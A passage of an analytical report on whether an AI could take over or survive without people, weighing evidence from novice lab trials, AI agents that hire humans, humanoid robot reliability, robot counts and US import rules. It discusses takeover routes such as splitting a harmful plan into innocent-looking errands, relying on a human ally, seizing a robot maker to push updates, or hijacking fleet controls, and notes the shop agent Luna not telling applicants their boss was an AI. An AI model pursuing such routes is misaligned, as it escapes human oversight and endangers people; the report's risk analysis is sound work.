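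The models caused some of the failures. In the DNA task, they often gave the wrong sequences or materials, and novices could not tell that these were wrong. Better models should make fewer such mistakes. The newest models in the trial, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, became available only in its last weeks and are now more than a year old.

There is some evidence for each side of Lee and Cotra's disagreement about unwritten knowledge. Even with access to the whole internet and 156 hours in the laboratory, about 94 per cent of people couldn't complete the main sequence, which supports Lee's view that textbooks don't replace the people who know how to do something. But more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, much more than Hong and colleagues had expected. Biologists had thought people learned this skill from a mentor.

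Project Fetch took place in the same summer with models of the same generation, and there the model's help halved the time the tasks took. The most likely reason is that the robot dog tasks were mostly code and configuration, which a model can write for the user, while laboratory work requires steady hands, which a model can't supply. The two experiments also measured different things, since Project Fetch timed eight Anthropic employees who used Claude every day and the laboratory experiment counted successes among novices.

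An AI would often have an easier task than the one in this trial of novices. Someone who already repairs power lines, for example, does not need to be taught the job. The trial is most relevant if the experts have died or refuse to work and an AI has to train replacements. Even then, the AI could teach for longer than eight weeks and give each person a single task.

### AI agents that hire people

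An AI also has to find workers and get them to do what it wants. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets people and software advertise for someone to do a physical or online task. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* reported that the first advertisements included $100 for holding up a sign in a crowd and a request to collect a registered package from a post office. It called the site "probably just a gimmick". RentAHuman claims to list more than 787,000 profiles.

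Software posts some of the jobs. For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected 303 advertisements on 20 February and found that 99 had come through channels meant for programs rather than the website. They couldn't establish how many an AI had posted on its own, because people can also use those channels. One account, named Clawdia, used the channel for AI agents to advertise for someone to make an urgent delivery.

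The 303 advertisements had received 50,953 applications, and the typical job paid $25. Little of the work seems to have been done. Only 37 jobs were marked as complete, and 35 of those showed that nobody had filled the position. A reporter for Ars Technica tried the site for two days and earned nothing (*I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman*, 2026).

YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, had people read 779 advertisements from a single day in May, nearly all from RentAHuman, and found that 48.5 per cent asked for something in the physical world. Of the 72 posted from accounts that the sites labelled as agents or bots, 75 per cent did. These labels are unreliable, and the 72 came from only 20 account names, so the difference may not mean much. Over half of all the advertisements had already been cancelled.

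The market was still small in October, when *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) described its success as symbolic for now. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) adds that researchers need to repeat these measurements on other sites and at other times to learn how common such hiring is.

Even so, the advertisements bear on Lee's claim that people won't help an AI unless they understand what they are doing and why. Mehta and Deshkumar found that all 99 jobs posted through the channels for programs described the employer as human. Thousands applied, though they could not tell from the label whether they would be working for a person. The jobs were errands, which need no explanation. An AI could divide a harmful plan into errands that each look innocent, and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* warns that websites will need filters that can recognise such combinations.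 Dividing up the years of skilled experiments that Lee has in mind would be much harder.

The longest-running documented case of an AI managing workers is a shop in San Francisco. Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company credit card and instructions to open a shop and make a profit. Luna runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. It posted job advertisements within five minutes, according to the company's account in The Indian Express's *AI hiring humans?*. It interviewed applicants by phone, offered jobs to about half of them, and ended up with two employees. It also hired painters for the shop, after first selecting Afghanistan as the painter's location.

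The two employees seem to have accepted an AI, Luna, as their manager without much difficulty. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that one of them, Felix Johnson, asked in his interview whether he would ever speak to a human, and Luna told him no. Luna had not told the applicants at the start that their boss would be an AI. It then failed to schedule anyone for opening day and had to find someone at the last minute.

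Luna has been a lenient manager. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and kept sending warnings and arranging extra training. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna recommended dismissal only after people at Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules. They then reviewed the decision and carried it out. By August the shop had made sales but no profit.

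In Stockholm, an AI agent called Mona ordered 120 eggs for Andon Labs' café, which has no stove. When the staff pointed this out, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they replied that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kilograms of tinned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. Willison (2026), quoting the company's account, notes that the baristas put Mona's odder purchases on a shelf where customers could see them.

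In the shop and the café, much of the common sense came from the workers. That is the reverse of Lee's scenario, in which the AI supplies the expertise and people supply the hands. This would not be a problem for an AI with loyal staff, who would correct its mistakes as the baristas did, but reluctant workers could cause a lot of damage just by following bad instructions exactly. *The Industrial Explosion* estimates that AI direction of human workers could raise physical output about tenfold, which assumes much better management than the shop and the café had.

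Neither business shows that an AI could hire people without human help. People at Andon Labs signed the shop's lease and helped with permits, which Luna found difficult. They also legally employ the staff, and Fortune (2026) quotes the company's promise that "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone". An AI acting against people's wishes would need a company or a human ally to do those things for it, like the ally who rents the headquarters in Karnofsky's story. The ally would know more than the shop assistants about what the AI was doing, and could report it.

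## Reliability of robots in paid work

Factory robots are meant to keep working without help, so the time between interventions matters more than the success rate. Companies seldom publish this time and instead tend to announce hours worked and parts moved. These figures are mainly useful for estimating how reliable a robot would have to be.

### Eleven months at BMW

The best-documented humanoid job was at BMW's car plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where the Californian company Figure AI tested its Figure 02 robot. The robot took sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and placed them to within 5 millimetres on a fixture, where ordinary robot arms welded them. According to Figure AI's own report, *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, the robot ran for more than 1,250 hours during the 11-month pilot, loaded over 90,000 parts and contributed to over 30,000 cars.

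These totals are consistent. At ten hours a day, five days a week, 1,250 hours is 25 weeks, which matches the company's mention of six months of daily running. The robot loaded three parts at a time, so 90,000 parts is 30,000 loads, or about one per car. That is 24 loads an hour, while BMW's line required one every 84 seconds, or nearly 43 an hour. Either the robot was slow or the 1,250 hours include a lot of waiting for the line. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*, a Czech article on humanoids in car factories, notes that carmakers hardly ever publish times for people and humanoids doing the same job, so the BMW figures are better evidence of endurance than of speed.

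Early in the pilot, Figure publicly claimed much more than BMW described. In February 2025 the company's founder, Brett Adcock, wrote that a fleet of its robots was performing "end-to-end operations" for the carmaker. A BMW spokesman told Del Rey (2025), in *Is the CEO of the heavily funded humanoid robot startup Figure AI*, that a single robot at a time was practising with parts outside production hours. The robot began working during production hours in March, still alone and on one task.

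BMW has since backed the main claim. Torka's *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, a company press release, gives the same total of 30,000 cars, though over ten months. It also announces a harder job for the next model, Figure 03, which will pick unsorted components out of large containers and arrange them on a trolley for the assembly line. BMW's decision to continue is moderate evidence that the first robot was useful, or at least promising, although neither company has disclosed what BMW paid.

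Figure's targets were to have all three parts in place in more than 99 per cent of loads and to need no human interventions in a shift. Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) notes that the company did not share data on how well the robots met these goals, so nobody outside Figure and BMW knows how close they came.

### From a success rate to a shift

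A success rate becomes a length of time once we know how fast the robot works. If a robot makes r attempts an hour and succeeds in a share s of them, it fails r × (1 − s) times an hour. The average time between failures is then:

T = 1 ÷ [r × (1 − s)]

At BMW's rate of 72 parts an hour, a robot that placed 99 per cent of parts correctly would fail about once every 83 minutes (1 ÷ (72 × 0.01) = 1.39 hours). To fail only once every 1,000 hours, it would have to place about 99.9986 per cent of parts correctly, misplacing one in 72,000.

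| Parts placed correctly | Average time between failures | Failures in a ten-hour shift |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 83 minutes | 7.2 |
| 99.9% | 14 hours | 0.7 |
| 99.99% | 139 hours | 0.07 |
| 99.9986% | 1,000 hours | 0.01 |

Figure counted a load as correct only if all three parts were in place, so its 99 per cent target was stricter than placing 99 per cent of parts correctly. At 24 loads an hour, a robot that only just met this target would fail about once every four hours, or two or three times a shift. It would therefore miss Figure's other target, of no interventions, unless it corrected nearly all of its own mistakes.

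Xiaomi has been testing a humanoid robot in its car factory, where it supplies nuts to a machine. According to *Robot awansował z praktykanta. Tylko jeden punkt dzieli robota Xiaomi od człowieka* (2026), an account of the company's results on the Polish technology site Chip.pl, the robot succeeded 90.2 per cent of the time in a three-hour run in March 2026 and 98 per cent in July. People manage about 99 per cent. If each attempt takes 76 seconds, the line's fastest required pace in March, the robot failed about every 13 minutes in March and every 63 minutes in July, while a person fails about every two hours.

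A person and a robot that both succeed 99 per cent of the time differ mostly in what happens after a failure. A worker who drops a nut picks it up, while a robot may need a technician. Chip.pl points out that Xiaomi has not published how often people had to step in, how long they took to fix problems or how often the robot needed servicing. On two newer tasks, sorting flexible side panels and folding empty containers, the robot succeeded 90 per cent of the time.

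### Other humanoids at work

Other companies have published similar or less detailed figures. Verdict's *Siemens trials Nvidia-powered humanoid robot for factory logistics* describes a wheeled robot from the British company Humanoid that moved 60 containers an hour at a Siemens factory in Germany. It ran for more than eight hours and had a success rate "above 90%". At 90%, it would have failed about every ten minutes, or nearly 50 times in eight hours.

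Agility Robotics claims the longest record. Its humanoid Digit, which carries plastic storage boxes called totes, has worked for more than 65,000 hours across all its sites. Gonzales (2026), in *Nvidia-Backed Agility Robotics Goes Public at $2.5B in Humanoid Robot Milestone*, reports that Digits have moved over 100,000 totes at one Georgia warehouse. Hours worked don't show how often somebody had to help. Agility is more cautious in its filings with the US financial regulator, since a company preparing to sell shares has legal reasons to be. *Производитель гуманоидных роботов Agility Robotics выходит на Nasdaq* (2026), a Russian report on those filings, says that Digit works at nine customer sites and that Agility's revenue last year was $1.8 million. More than half of that came from selling five robots to one of its investors.

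UBTech, a Chinese manufacturer, told the Financial Times that its Walker S2 humanoid is only 30 to 50 per cent as productive as a human worker. Companies rarely volunteer figures like that, which makes this one easier to believe. Jacobs reports in *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans* that a person has to change the robot's hands when it moves to a different task.

Figure livestreamed an endurance test from its own building in May 2026. HumanProgress' *humanoid robots process 250k packages without failure* reports the company's claim that its newer Figure 03 robots handled nearly 250,000 packages in 200 hours, about one every three seconds, without a hardware failure. The robots turned each package so that its label faced down on a conveyor belt. techAU's *Figure’s fleet of Humanoid Robots just sorted 80,000 packages in 64 hours* reports that the belt returned the packages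 to the chute they had come from, so the robots never ran out of packages. Robots swapped places when their batteries ran low.

The robots also dropped boxes. Infobae's *Robots humanoides trabajaron 24 horas, lo transmitieron en vivo* (2026) describes some that stayed on the floor because the robot could not retrieve them. A lost box does no harm on a closed loop, but in a warehouse it is a customer's parcel and somebody has to fetch it. A count of hardware failures leaves out these dropped boxes.

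Even for hardware, 200 hours is a short record. If failures strike at random, a working position that fails every 67 hours on average would still run for 200 hours without a failure about 5 per cent of the time. The test therefore rules out robots that break every day or two, but not robots that break every week. eWeek's *Figure AI’s Robots Work 17-Hour Shift, Sort 22,000 Packages* stresses that the evidence comes from Figure, not an independent audit.

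### Batteries, wear and safety

Digit 4, the model now in use, runs for two minutes for every minute it spends charging, so it can work at most 16 hours a day. A customer therefore needs three robots to keep two jobs going round the clock. Agility Robotics' *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work* promises 90 minutes of work from a nine-minute charge, which would raise the limit to nearly 22 hours.

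Robots can charge without human help. UBTech's demonstration robots swap their own batteries, and Figure 03 charges wirelessly. Replacing worn-out batteries without people is harder. A robot that charged for nine minutes after every 90 would do so 14 or 15 times a day, so a battery good for 5,000 charges would wear out in under a year. Agility's supplier says its batteries last exceptionally long, but someone will still have to open the robot when they fail.

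The forearm failed more often than any other part at BMW. Figure had packed wrist motors, wiring and a small circuit board into a narrow space that got hot. In Figure 03, its engineers removed the board and the moving cables, so the robot's main computer communicates directly with each wrist motor. They could make this change because they had broken forearms to examine and a factory that could build redesigned ones.

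Hands will probably keep wearing out even in better designs. In *Physical AI Is Enabled By Mechanical Hardware*, a Science Robotics article, Agility Robotics co-founder Jonathan Hurst predicts that robot fingers will use tendons, which are cords pulled by motors in the forearm. Tendons are the most efficient way to apply a large force at the end of a thin finger, but Hurst expects them to wear out and need regular replacement, like the soles of the robot's feet. He has shares in a robot manufacturer, so he has an interest in arguing that hardware matters, but little to gain from telling customers that the hands will wear out.

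Repairs also need parts, and the supply may not last as long as the robots. In September 2026 Figure AI retired all its Figure 02 robots, the model that had worked at BMW until the previous year. The company says in *F.02 Decommission* (2026) that maintaining them "no longer makes sense" as its newer fleet grows. Taking them apart would have occupied its technical staff and delayed the next model, so Figure trained the robots to jump into a bucket of molten steel at a Finnish foundry. An AI that had seized a few hundred of these robots would have had trouble getting replacement parts, because most were custom-built and only Figure had the designs. It could have kept some robots running by taking parts from others, but the fleet would have shrunk each time.

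Safety also keeps people involved. Associated Press' *Agility Robotics heads to Wall Street in a $2.5B bet* (2026) notes that ordinary industrial robots are so large and fast that factories usually have to fence them off from workers. When a part jams inside the fence, someone has to stop the machine, go in and start it again. Humanoids add another danger because they can fall on someone nearby if they lose power. Agility says that Digit 5 will detect people and move away, stop or sit down when they come too close, and that a separate safety controller will oversee its response. Hurst writes that robots also need motors that apply only safe forces, with enough built-in backup to earn a safety certificate. Agility is helping to write the first international standard for humanoids, which is unfinished.

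Safety rules would slow the spread of robots while people are in charge, but they wouldn't constrain robots if there were no people left to protect. The robots' batteries, forearms and tendons would wear out just as quickly either way.

### The last 1 per cent

Self-driving cars show how long it can take to make a mostly correct system reliable. Lee told Cotra that about ten years ago, Waymo's software was handling 99 per cent of cases correctly, and observers found it very hard to predict from the trend when it would reach 99.99 per cent. Lee thinks Waymo now has working technology but will still need years to make most taxis driverless, because factories take time to build and regulators take time to approve the cars. For Starship's delivery robots, most of the delay seems to have come after the technology worked.

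The failure rate of Xiaomi's nut-handling robot fell almost fivefold in four months. If it kept falling at that pace, the robot would reach 1,000 hours between failures in about a year and a half. But that pace may not last, because engineers usually fix the most common failures first. The remaining failures are rare and varied, and a robot may have to work for weeks before one occurs. Waymo's ten-year record is a better guide to that stage than Xiaomi's four months of results. However, Xiaomi can accept a higher failure rate than Waymo, because a robot that drops a nut does much less harm than a car that hits someone.

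The 1 per cent of a job that Lee expects robots to leave for people can be very little work. If a robot fails every 83 minutes and each failure takes five minutes to fix, one technician could in principle look after 16 robots in the same hall. If it fails every 1,000 hours, one technician could look after thousands. A remote mine with ten of these more reliable robots would need help only about once every four days, but someone would still have to be able to get there. As robots improve, the number of technicians needed falls to about one per site, and further improvement then reduces it little.

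A person or a capable AI could handle many of these calls remotely, for example by seeing through the robot's cameras that a box had jammed and steering the arm free. Remote control doesn't help if the arm itself is broken.

Specialised robots already work this way on a large scale. Boston Dynamics' Stretch robots, which empty trailers and shipping containers, unload about 800,000 boxes a week by the company's count (*Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes*, Robotics & Automation News, 2026). Customers can move the people who used to do the lifting to other work, including operating the robots. If even one box in a thousand needed a person, people would have to step in 800 times a week. This is close to the future Lee expects.

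An AI with a large fleet might not need the technicians if its robots could repair each other. Lee accepted that a fleet of a thousand could keep going this way even if each robot broke down weekly. If another robot could fix each breakdown in two hours, repairs would take up little more than 1 per cent of the fleet's working time.

Skill and parts are the harder requirements. A thousand robots that break weekly need 52,000 repairs a year. Rewiring a forearm is much fiddlier than placing sheet metal or turning over a package, and no robot in these deployments had to do anything similar. The AI could avoid repairs by replacing broken robots, which takes little dexterity, but it would then need 52,000 new robots a year to keep a thousand working, or 52 million a year to keep a million working. Designers could also build robots from modules that another robot could unclip and replace. The fleet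 would then need a supply of modules, such as forearms, instead of whole robots, which would be much cheaper but still require a factory.

The robotics company Figure says that a faulty robot can leave the floor for maintenance while another takes its place, according to Fox News' *Humanoid robots work nonstop in package test*. This keeps the packages moving, provided the faulty robot can still walk and someone is available to repair it.

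### What an open policy could change

Figure and Humanoid both ran their own private software in these tests, so the results don't show how an open policy would do in paid work. They do give some idea of which failures better software could prevent. Let a be the share of its mistakes that a robot corrects by itself, and H the average number of hours between hardware failures. The average time between calls for a person is then:

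T = 1 ÷ [r × (1 − s) × (1 − a) + 1 ÷ H]

Suppose the BMW robot placed 99 per cent of its parts correctly and its hardware failed every 200 hours. If it could not recover from its mistakes, it would need a person every 83 minutes. If it corrected nine mistakes in ten, it would need one every 13 hours, and if it corrected 99 in a hundred, every 82 hours. With perfect software, it would still need a person every 200 hours because of hardware failures. Software mistakes would therefore cause nearly all the interventions at first, but hardware failures would cause nearly all of them as the software approached perfection.

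**Recovery from errors.** A developer who taught an open policy to pick up dropped boxes could publish the new weights for every owner of a similar robot to use. Figure says its own software resets the robot automatically when it gets stuck, but the boxes left on the floor during the livestream suggest that it cannot yet handle some common mistakes. A robot may also be physically unable to retry a task after falling over or denting a part.

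**Adaptation to new sites.** The BMW robot did a single task in a place that people had prepared for it. Centrum.cz reports that humanoids tend to slow down or stop when a part or its position changes. Better training data seems to help a great deal. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports Figure's claim that its latest model completed 56 per cent of household tasks, such as making beds and folding towels, in 30 homes it had not been trained in, compared with 9 per cent for a version trained without the company's recordings of human behaviour. If this result holds up, models learn to work in unfamiliar buildings mostly from data, and a developer can release that ability with the weights, although a robot that fails at almost half its tasks still needs a person in every home.

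Software can do much less about problems with motors, batteries and other parts. A policy that moved more gently might make joints last longer, and one that noticed a motor heating up could send the robot for repair before it failed. Hurst argues that no software will close the gap between robots and people at soft, forceful work such as assembly. That is probably too strong for many tasks, given how well people did with the same arms in the RoboDojo trials, but the claim is hard to dispute when it comes to wear. Even with a perfect policy, a thousand robots working round the clock would need five repairs an hour if each had a hardware failure every 200 hours.

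## Numbers of robots and who can command them

A fleet that loses a few robots a day can keep working if it is large enough, so the number of robots also matters to the dependence argument. The number that would follow an AI's commands matters just as much.

### How many humanoids there are

Estimates of how many humanoids makers sold in 2025 differ by a factor of two or more. The lowest, about 7,000, comes from the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). The federation, a trade body, has compiled robot statistics for thirty years, but this was its first count of humanoids. The research firm Omdia estimated about 13,000, according to a January press release from Agibot (2026), the Shanghai company that Omdia ranked first. CBS News' *Humanoid robot imports banned as U.S. targets Chinese products* (2026) gives a later Omdia figure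 of around 15,000.

The latest counts run to the end of June 2026. Hindustan Times reports Smart Analytics Global's total, and TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) breaks it down by maker. The Standard (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper, reports Counterpoint Research's count, and Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) summarises IDC's.

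| Counter | Period | Humanoids | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Federation of Robotics | 2025 | about 7,000 | robots over 140 cm tall, for industrial and professional use |
| Omdia, in January | 2025 | about 13,000 | all shipments, apparently with half-size and wheeled models |
| Omdia, by July | 2025 | around 15,000 | all shipments |
| Smart Analytics Global | first half of 2026 | 19,100 | 8,400 from Agibot, 5,900 from Unitree |
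| Counterpoint | first half of 2026 | over 22,000 | 9,700 from Agibot, over 7,000 from Unitree |
| IDC | first half of 2026 | nearly 25,000 | over 8,600 from Agibot, about 5,000 from Unitree |

Height probably explains much of the gap for 2025. Unitree's G1, the humanoid in Berman and colleagues' simulations, is about 130 cm tall and would fall below the federation's height cutoff, as would Agibot's half-size models. Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026) reports that the federation also excludes consumer and military robots, though it does not require legs. Smart Analytics Global expects shipments to nearly triple to about 60,000 this year, which implies that it counted a little over 20,000 for 2025, even more than Omdia.

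Smaller makers account for most of the difference between the 2026 counts. Excluding Agibot and Unitree, Smart Analytics Global counted about 4,800 robots, Counterpoint 5,300 and IDC 11,400. IDC may have surveyed more companies or included machines that the others would not call humanoids. The counts also differ for the big makers. Unitree shipped about 5,000 robots by one count and over 7,000 by another.

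The estimates agree that humanoid shipments are growing fast from a low base. Their growth rates imply that makers shipped between 4,700 and 5,500 humanoids in the first half of 2025, so shipments rose roughly four- to fivefold by the first half of 2026. Adding Omdia's 2025 figures to the 2026 counts gives 32,000 to 40,000 humanoids shipped over eighteen months.

### What buyers want them for

Most of these robots are not doing people's jobs. IDC estimates that about 69 per cent of shipments in the first half of 2026, or some 17,000 robots, went to laboratories, classrooms, exhibition stages and government data centres, down from 83.8 per cent a year earlier. The data centres are probably sites where people operate robots to record training data. Fewer than 8,000 robots went to factories, shops, warehouses and tourism combined.

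Smart Analytics Global reports nearly the reverse, with industrial and commercial uses making up more than 70 per cent of shipments. The two firms may be classifying the same robots differently. Agibot lists reception work, stage performances, factory work, parcel sorting, security patrols, data collection and teaching among the uses of its robots. A robot that a shopping centre rents for dance performances could count as "commercial" in one report and "exhibition" in the other.

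Other evidence favours IDC's picture. Counterpoint expects service and industrial uses to overtake performance, data production and research over the next five years, which implies they have not done so yet. Susanne Bieller, the federation's secretary general, told Reuters that many of the humanoids sold in 2025 went to research institutions or to companies using them to generate data for AI models, and that carmakers were trying them out in single or double digits per plant. In its press release, the federation describes the same 7,000 robots as intended for uses beyond research and entertainment, so even a strict count seems to include many machines that are not yet in regular use.

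The robots that generate data still matter to the dependence argument because their recordings can improve the policies other robots use, including any that developers release openly.

Humanoids are also becoming cheaper. IDC puts the average price at just under $30,000, down from about $37,000 a year earlier, and total revenue for the half-year at over $740 million. A human ally with $30 million could buy a thousand of them, or about 4 per cent of world output for six months. A company could afford this, but the makers would find an order that size hard to overlook.

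### Arms, carts and people

Humanoids are less than 1 per cent of the world's working robots. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, up from about 542,000 in 2024, and now have five million in operation. Most are arms that weld, paint or lift. The federation also counted almost 250,000 professional service robots, up from 199,000 the year before. That count covers only the 238 suppliers surveyed, so the true total is higher.

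| Type of robot | Sold or installed in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Humanoids | 7,000 to about 20,000, depending on the counter |
| Industrial robots | over 600,000 |
| Transport and logistics robots | 117,500 |
| Other professional service robots | about 130,000 |
| Consumer robots, mostly for the home | almost 34.2 million |

Consumer robots are the most numerous and the least useful to an AI, since a machine that vacuums floors can't do much else. Transport robots, such as warehouse carts, can move goods but usually can't pick anything up. An industrial arm can handle heavy and delicate objects, but it is fixed in place and normally repeats a program that an engineer wrote for one job.

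These machines work alongside far more people. The International Federation of Robotics' *Press Releases* (2026) give a world average of 152 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, or one for every 66. With five million robots, that implies about 330 million employees. Even if every robot ran day and night, about four times as many hours as a person works, employees would still work roughly sixteen hours for each robot hour. South Korea, the most automated country, has one robot for every nine employees.

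In China the ratio rose by 147 per cent between 2020 and 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Robot Density Highest in South Korea, Singapore and Germany*. But it doesn't measure how much work the robots could do without people. If every person left a South Korean car plant, its robot arms would weld only until the parts ran out.

Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people. If that is right, the five million industrial robots are already within a factor of ten of that number, while the forty thousand humanoids are closer to a thousandth of it. The industrial arms are limited by what they can do and where they are. Open policies could help with the first limit by giving an existing arm more than one job. Someone would still have to add cameras, perhaps change the gripper, record examples and connect the arm to a computer that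 can run the policy. If the arm is on a working production line, its owner would also have to accept the lost output.

### Who can command a robot

A robot matters to the takeover argument only if an AI can control it. Several thousand humanoids in university laboratories would do little to help an AI take over if each laboratory controls its own.

Owners might hand over control because it saves them money. A warehouse company could let an AI assign jobs to its carts, then choose which carts to repair, then decide how many to buy. Karnofsky's story of a takeover begins much like this. An owner can take control back as long as somebody can switch the machines off and the staff still know how to run the site without them. That gets harder once the company has laid off those staff.

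Renting reduces the number of people whose consent matters. Customers in the United States now mostly rent professional service robots instead of buying them, according to the federation. The supplier usually handles software and repairs, so one supplier may be able to command robots in hundreds of buildings that belong to other companies. The federation also notes that current humanoids often need a person to operate them remotely, and that person could be working for an AI.

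Makers can also change how a robot behaves after they have sold it. When the United States restricted foreign robots in July, regulators issued a waiver allowing models already on sale to receive software updates until at least 1 January 2029, according to the law firm Steptoe. Owners need these updates because some repair security flaws, but an AI that controlled a maker could use them to put its own software on all of that maker's robots at once.

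Agibot, the largest maker in the industry, shipped over 5,100 humanoids in 2025 and between 8,400 and 9,700 in the following six months. That makes about 14,000, or a third to two-fifths of all the humanoids shipped in that time. If the company can update all of them, and its customers use them as the buyers in IDC's data do, about 31 per cent, or 4,300 robots, would be in factories, shops and similar places, and the rest in laboratories or on stage. An AI that took over Agibot would then gain fewer workers than one large car plant employs.

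An intruder who broke into a fleet's control systems could command it without the consent of either the owner or the maker.

The importance of access to robots depends on what the AI is trying to do. To take control while people are still around, it needs robots that obey it and that nobody can quickly switch off. If it had to survive without people, no owners would be left to object, but it would still have to get into each robot's controller.

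An open policy helps most clearly when an AI's ally has bought or rented the robot. Nobody disputes the ally's right to use it, and with a downloaded policy the ally doesn't need to license anyone's software. Research robots are particularly suitable because their buyers expect to run their own programs. Research humanoids do the least useful work of any humanoids today, but they are among the easiest to run with an open policy.

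An AI that controlled a robot maker would gain much less from open policies, since it would already have the company's own policies. The same is true when an owner gives an AI control of a fleet that already works. In both cases, what the AI can do depends on its access to the fleet.

Open policies can also take command away from makers. A factory owner who distrusts a supplier could run an open policy on an on-site computer, so the robots would keep working if the supplier disappeared or turned hostile. This protection would be incomplete because a policy usually relies on the maker's lower-level software to drive the motors, but the owner could stop accepting updates without losing the robots' skills.

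### Chinese makers and the American import rules

Chinese makers accounted for 95 per cent of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 by IDC's count and over 97 per cent by Smart Analytics Global's. CBS News reported an earlier estimate of roughly 85 per cent and said that Tesla and Figure each shipped a few hundred humanoids or fewer in 2025. Customers in China bought about 78 per cent of the humanoids shipped.

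The other 22 per cent, about 5,500 robots, went to buyers elsewhere. Non-Chinese makers supplied at most 5 per cent of the world total, so at least three-quarters of the humanoids sold outside China also came from Chinese makers. Industrial robots are less concentrated. China installed 354,000 of them in 2025, 59 per cent of the world total and about nine times as many as the United States, but Chinese makers supplied only 55 per cent of those.

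Most robots are therefore in one country, under companies that answer to one government. An AI could do little with them unless it had taken over those companies or that government. A takeover confined to American institutions could draw on 38,500 newly installed industrial robots a year and very few humanoids.

American officials have worried about the same concentration for different reasons. On 28 July 2026 the FCC (2026), the US communications regulator, added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List. Equipment on the list can't get the FCC authorisation that most electronic devices need before they can be imported or sold in the United States. The FCC acted on a determination by national security agencies, which warned that hostile actors could use the robots to spy on Americans or could "remotely commandeer" them.

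News reports generally call this a ban on Chinese humanoids, but the rule differs from that description in several ways:

- It covers robots from every foreign country. FCC's *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026), the legal notice, identifies the equipment by where companies produce it, not by who they are.
- It covers more than humanoids. Steptoe's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) lists autonomous mobile robots and four-legged robots as well.
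- It applies only to new models. Shops can keep importing and selling models that the FCC has already authorised, and owners can keep using them.
- Federal agencies can still buy foreign robots, and the Department of War can exempt particular models or classes.

*Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the rule as neutral between countries on its face but widely understood to be aimed at Chinese technology. Reuters' *Trump administration bans Chinese humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the FCC is expected to exempt many non-Chinese suppliers, as it did after similar bans on drones and routers. The FCC could also withdraw the authorisations of models already on sale. The robot entry did not change over the summer, since the August revisions described by Cooley (2026), another law firm, concern power inverters.

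The rule could slow American work on open policies as well as limit Chinese makers' access. NVIDIA, which publishes GR00T, built its reference humanoid on a Unitree body, according to CBS News. NVIDIA told Reuters that Unitree's biggest customers are American academic and research institutions. These customers can keep buying current models, but not new ones without an exemption. If American makers can't offer research robots at a similar price, fewer laboratories will be able to run tests of policies on humanoids, including safety tests.

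The rule has a mixed effect on takeover risk. Fewer new robots in American buildings will take updates from companies in China, which removes one way for a hostile government, or an AI in control of a Chinese maker, to reach them. But American buyers will have fewer suppliers, and each will command a larger share of the country's robots. The rule does not limit what an American maker can do to the robots it has sold, or what an AI could do with that maker's servers.

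## Task inventories and models of robot growth

Manufacturers have shipped up to 40,000 humanoid robots since the start of 2025, far too few to run an economy even if an AI controlled all of them. To survive without people, an AI would need machines that could do every essential job and factories that could build enough of those machines. Researchers have studied the jobs by listing tasks and judging which ones a robot could do, and the factories by modeling how fast the number of robots could grow once robots do the building.

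Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, presents one of the most detailed models of robot growth. Binder, who works at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), defines *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) as AI that can do people's cognitive work at a competitive cost. He concludes that if AGI arrived, a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year. He has also drawn up an inventory of the work such an economy would involve.

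### The work of a self-building economy

The inventory covers only the industries that machines would need in order to make more machines, so it leaves out waiters, doctors and lawyers. It splits each occupation into the activities listed in O*NET, the US government's database of what jobs involve, and weights each activity by the number of people who do it.

| Kind of work | Share of the labour | What would replace the person |
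|---|---|---|
| Work that needs no body, or that a machine economy could drop | over half | software, mostly for records, paperwork and coordination |
| Operating machines such as cars and cranes | 6% | sensors on the machine and an AI to steer it |
| Reading instruments, measuring and inspecting | 8% | fixed sensors, or a cheap drone that carries them |
| Moving and handling things | 33% | robot bodies |

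Waymo's taxis drive themselves in more than ten American cities, and driverless haul trucks are increasingly common in mines. He expects an AI with human abilities to learn to operate other machines as people do, in several thousand hours at most.

The remaining third, manual work, is harder. By his rough count, half of it is in factories, 32 per cent is outdoors and 18 per cent is maintenance and repair. Maintenance and repair therefore make up only about 6 per cent of all labour (0.18 × 33), but a machine economy would stop without them.

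Factories are the easiest case because their owners can arrange the building to suit the machines. Industrial arms have long been stronger and more precise than people, but they have been limited to repetitive jobs because engineers had to plan every movement in advance, which costs several times as much as the arm. An AI that could see what it was doing would remove much of that expense. It could also use a process that fails one time in a thousand, if it noticed the failure and sent an arm to deal with it.

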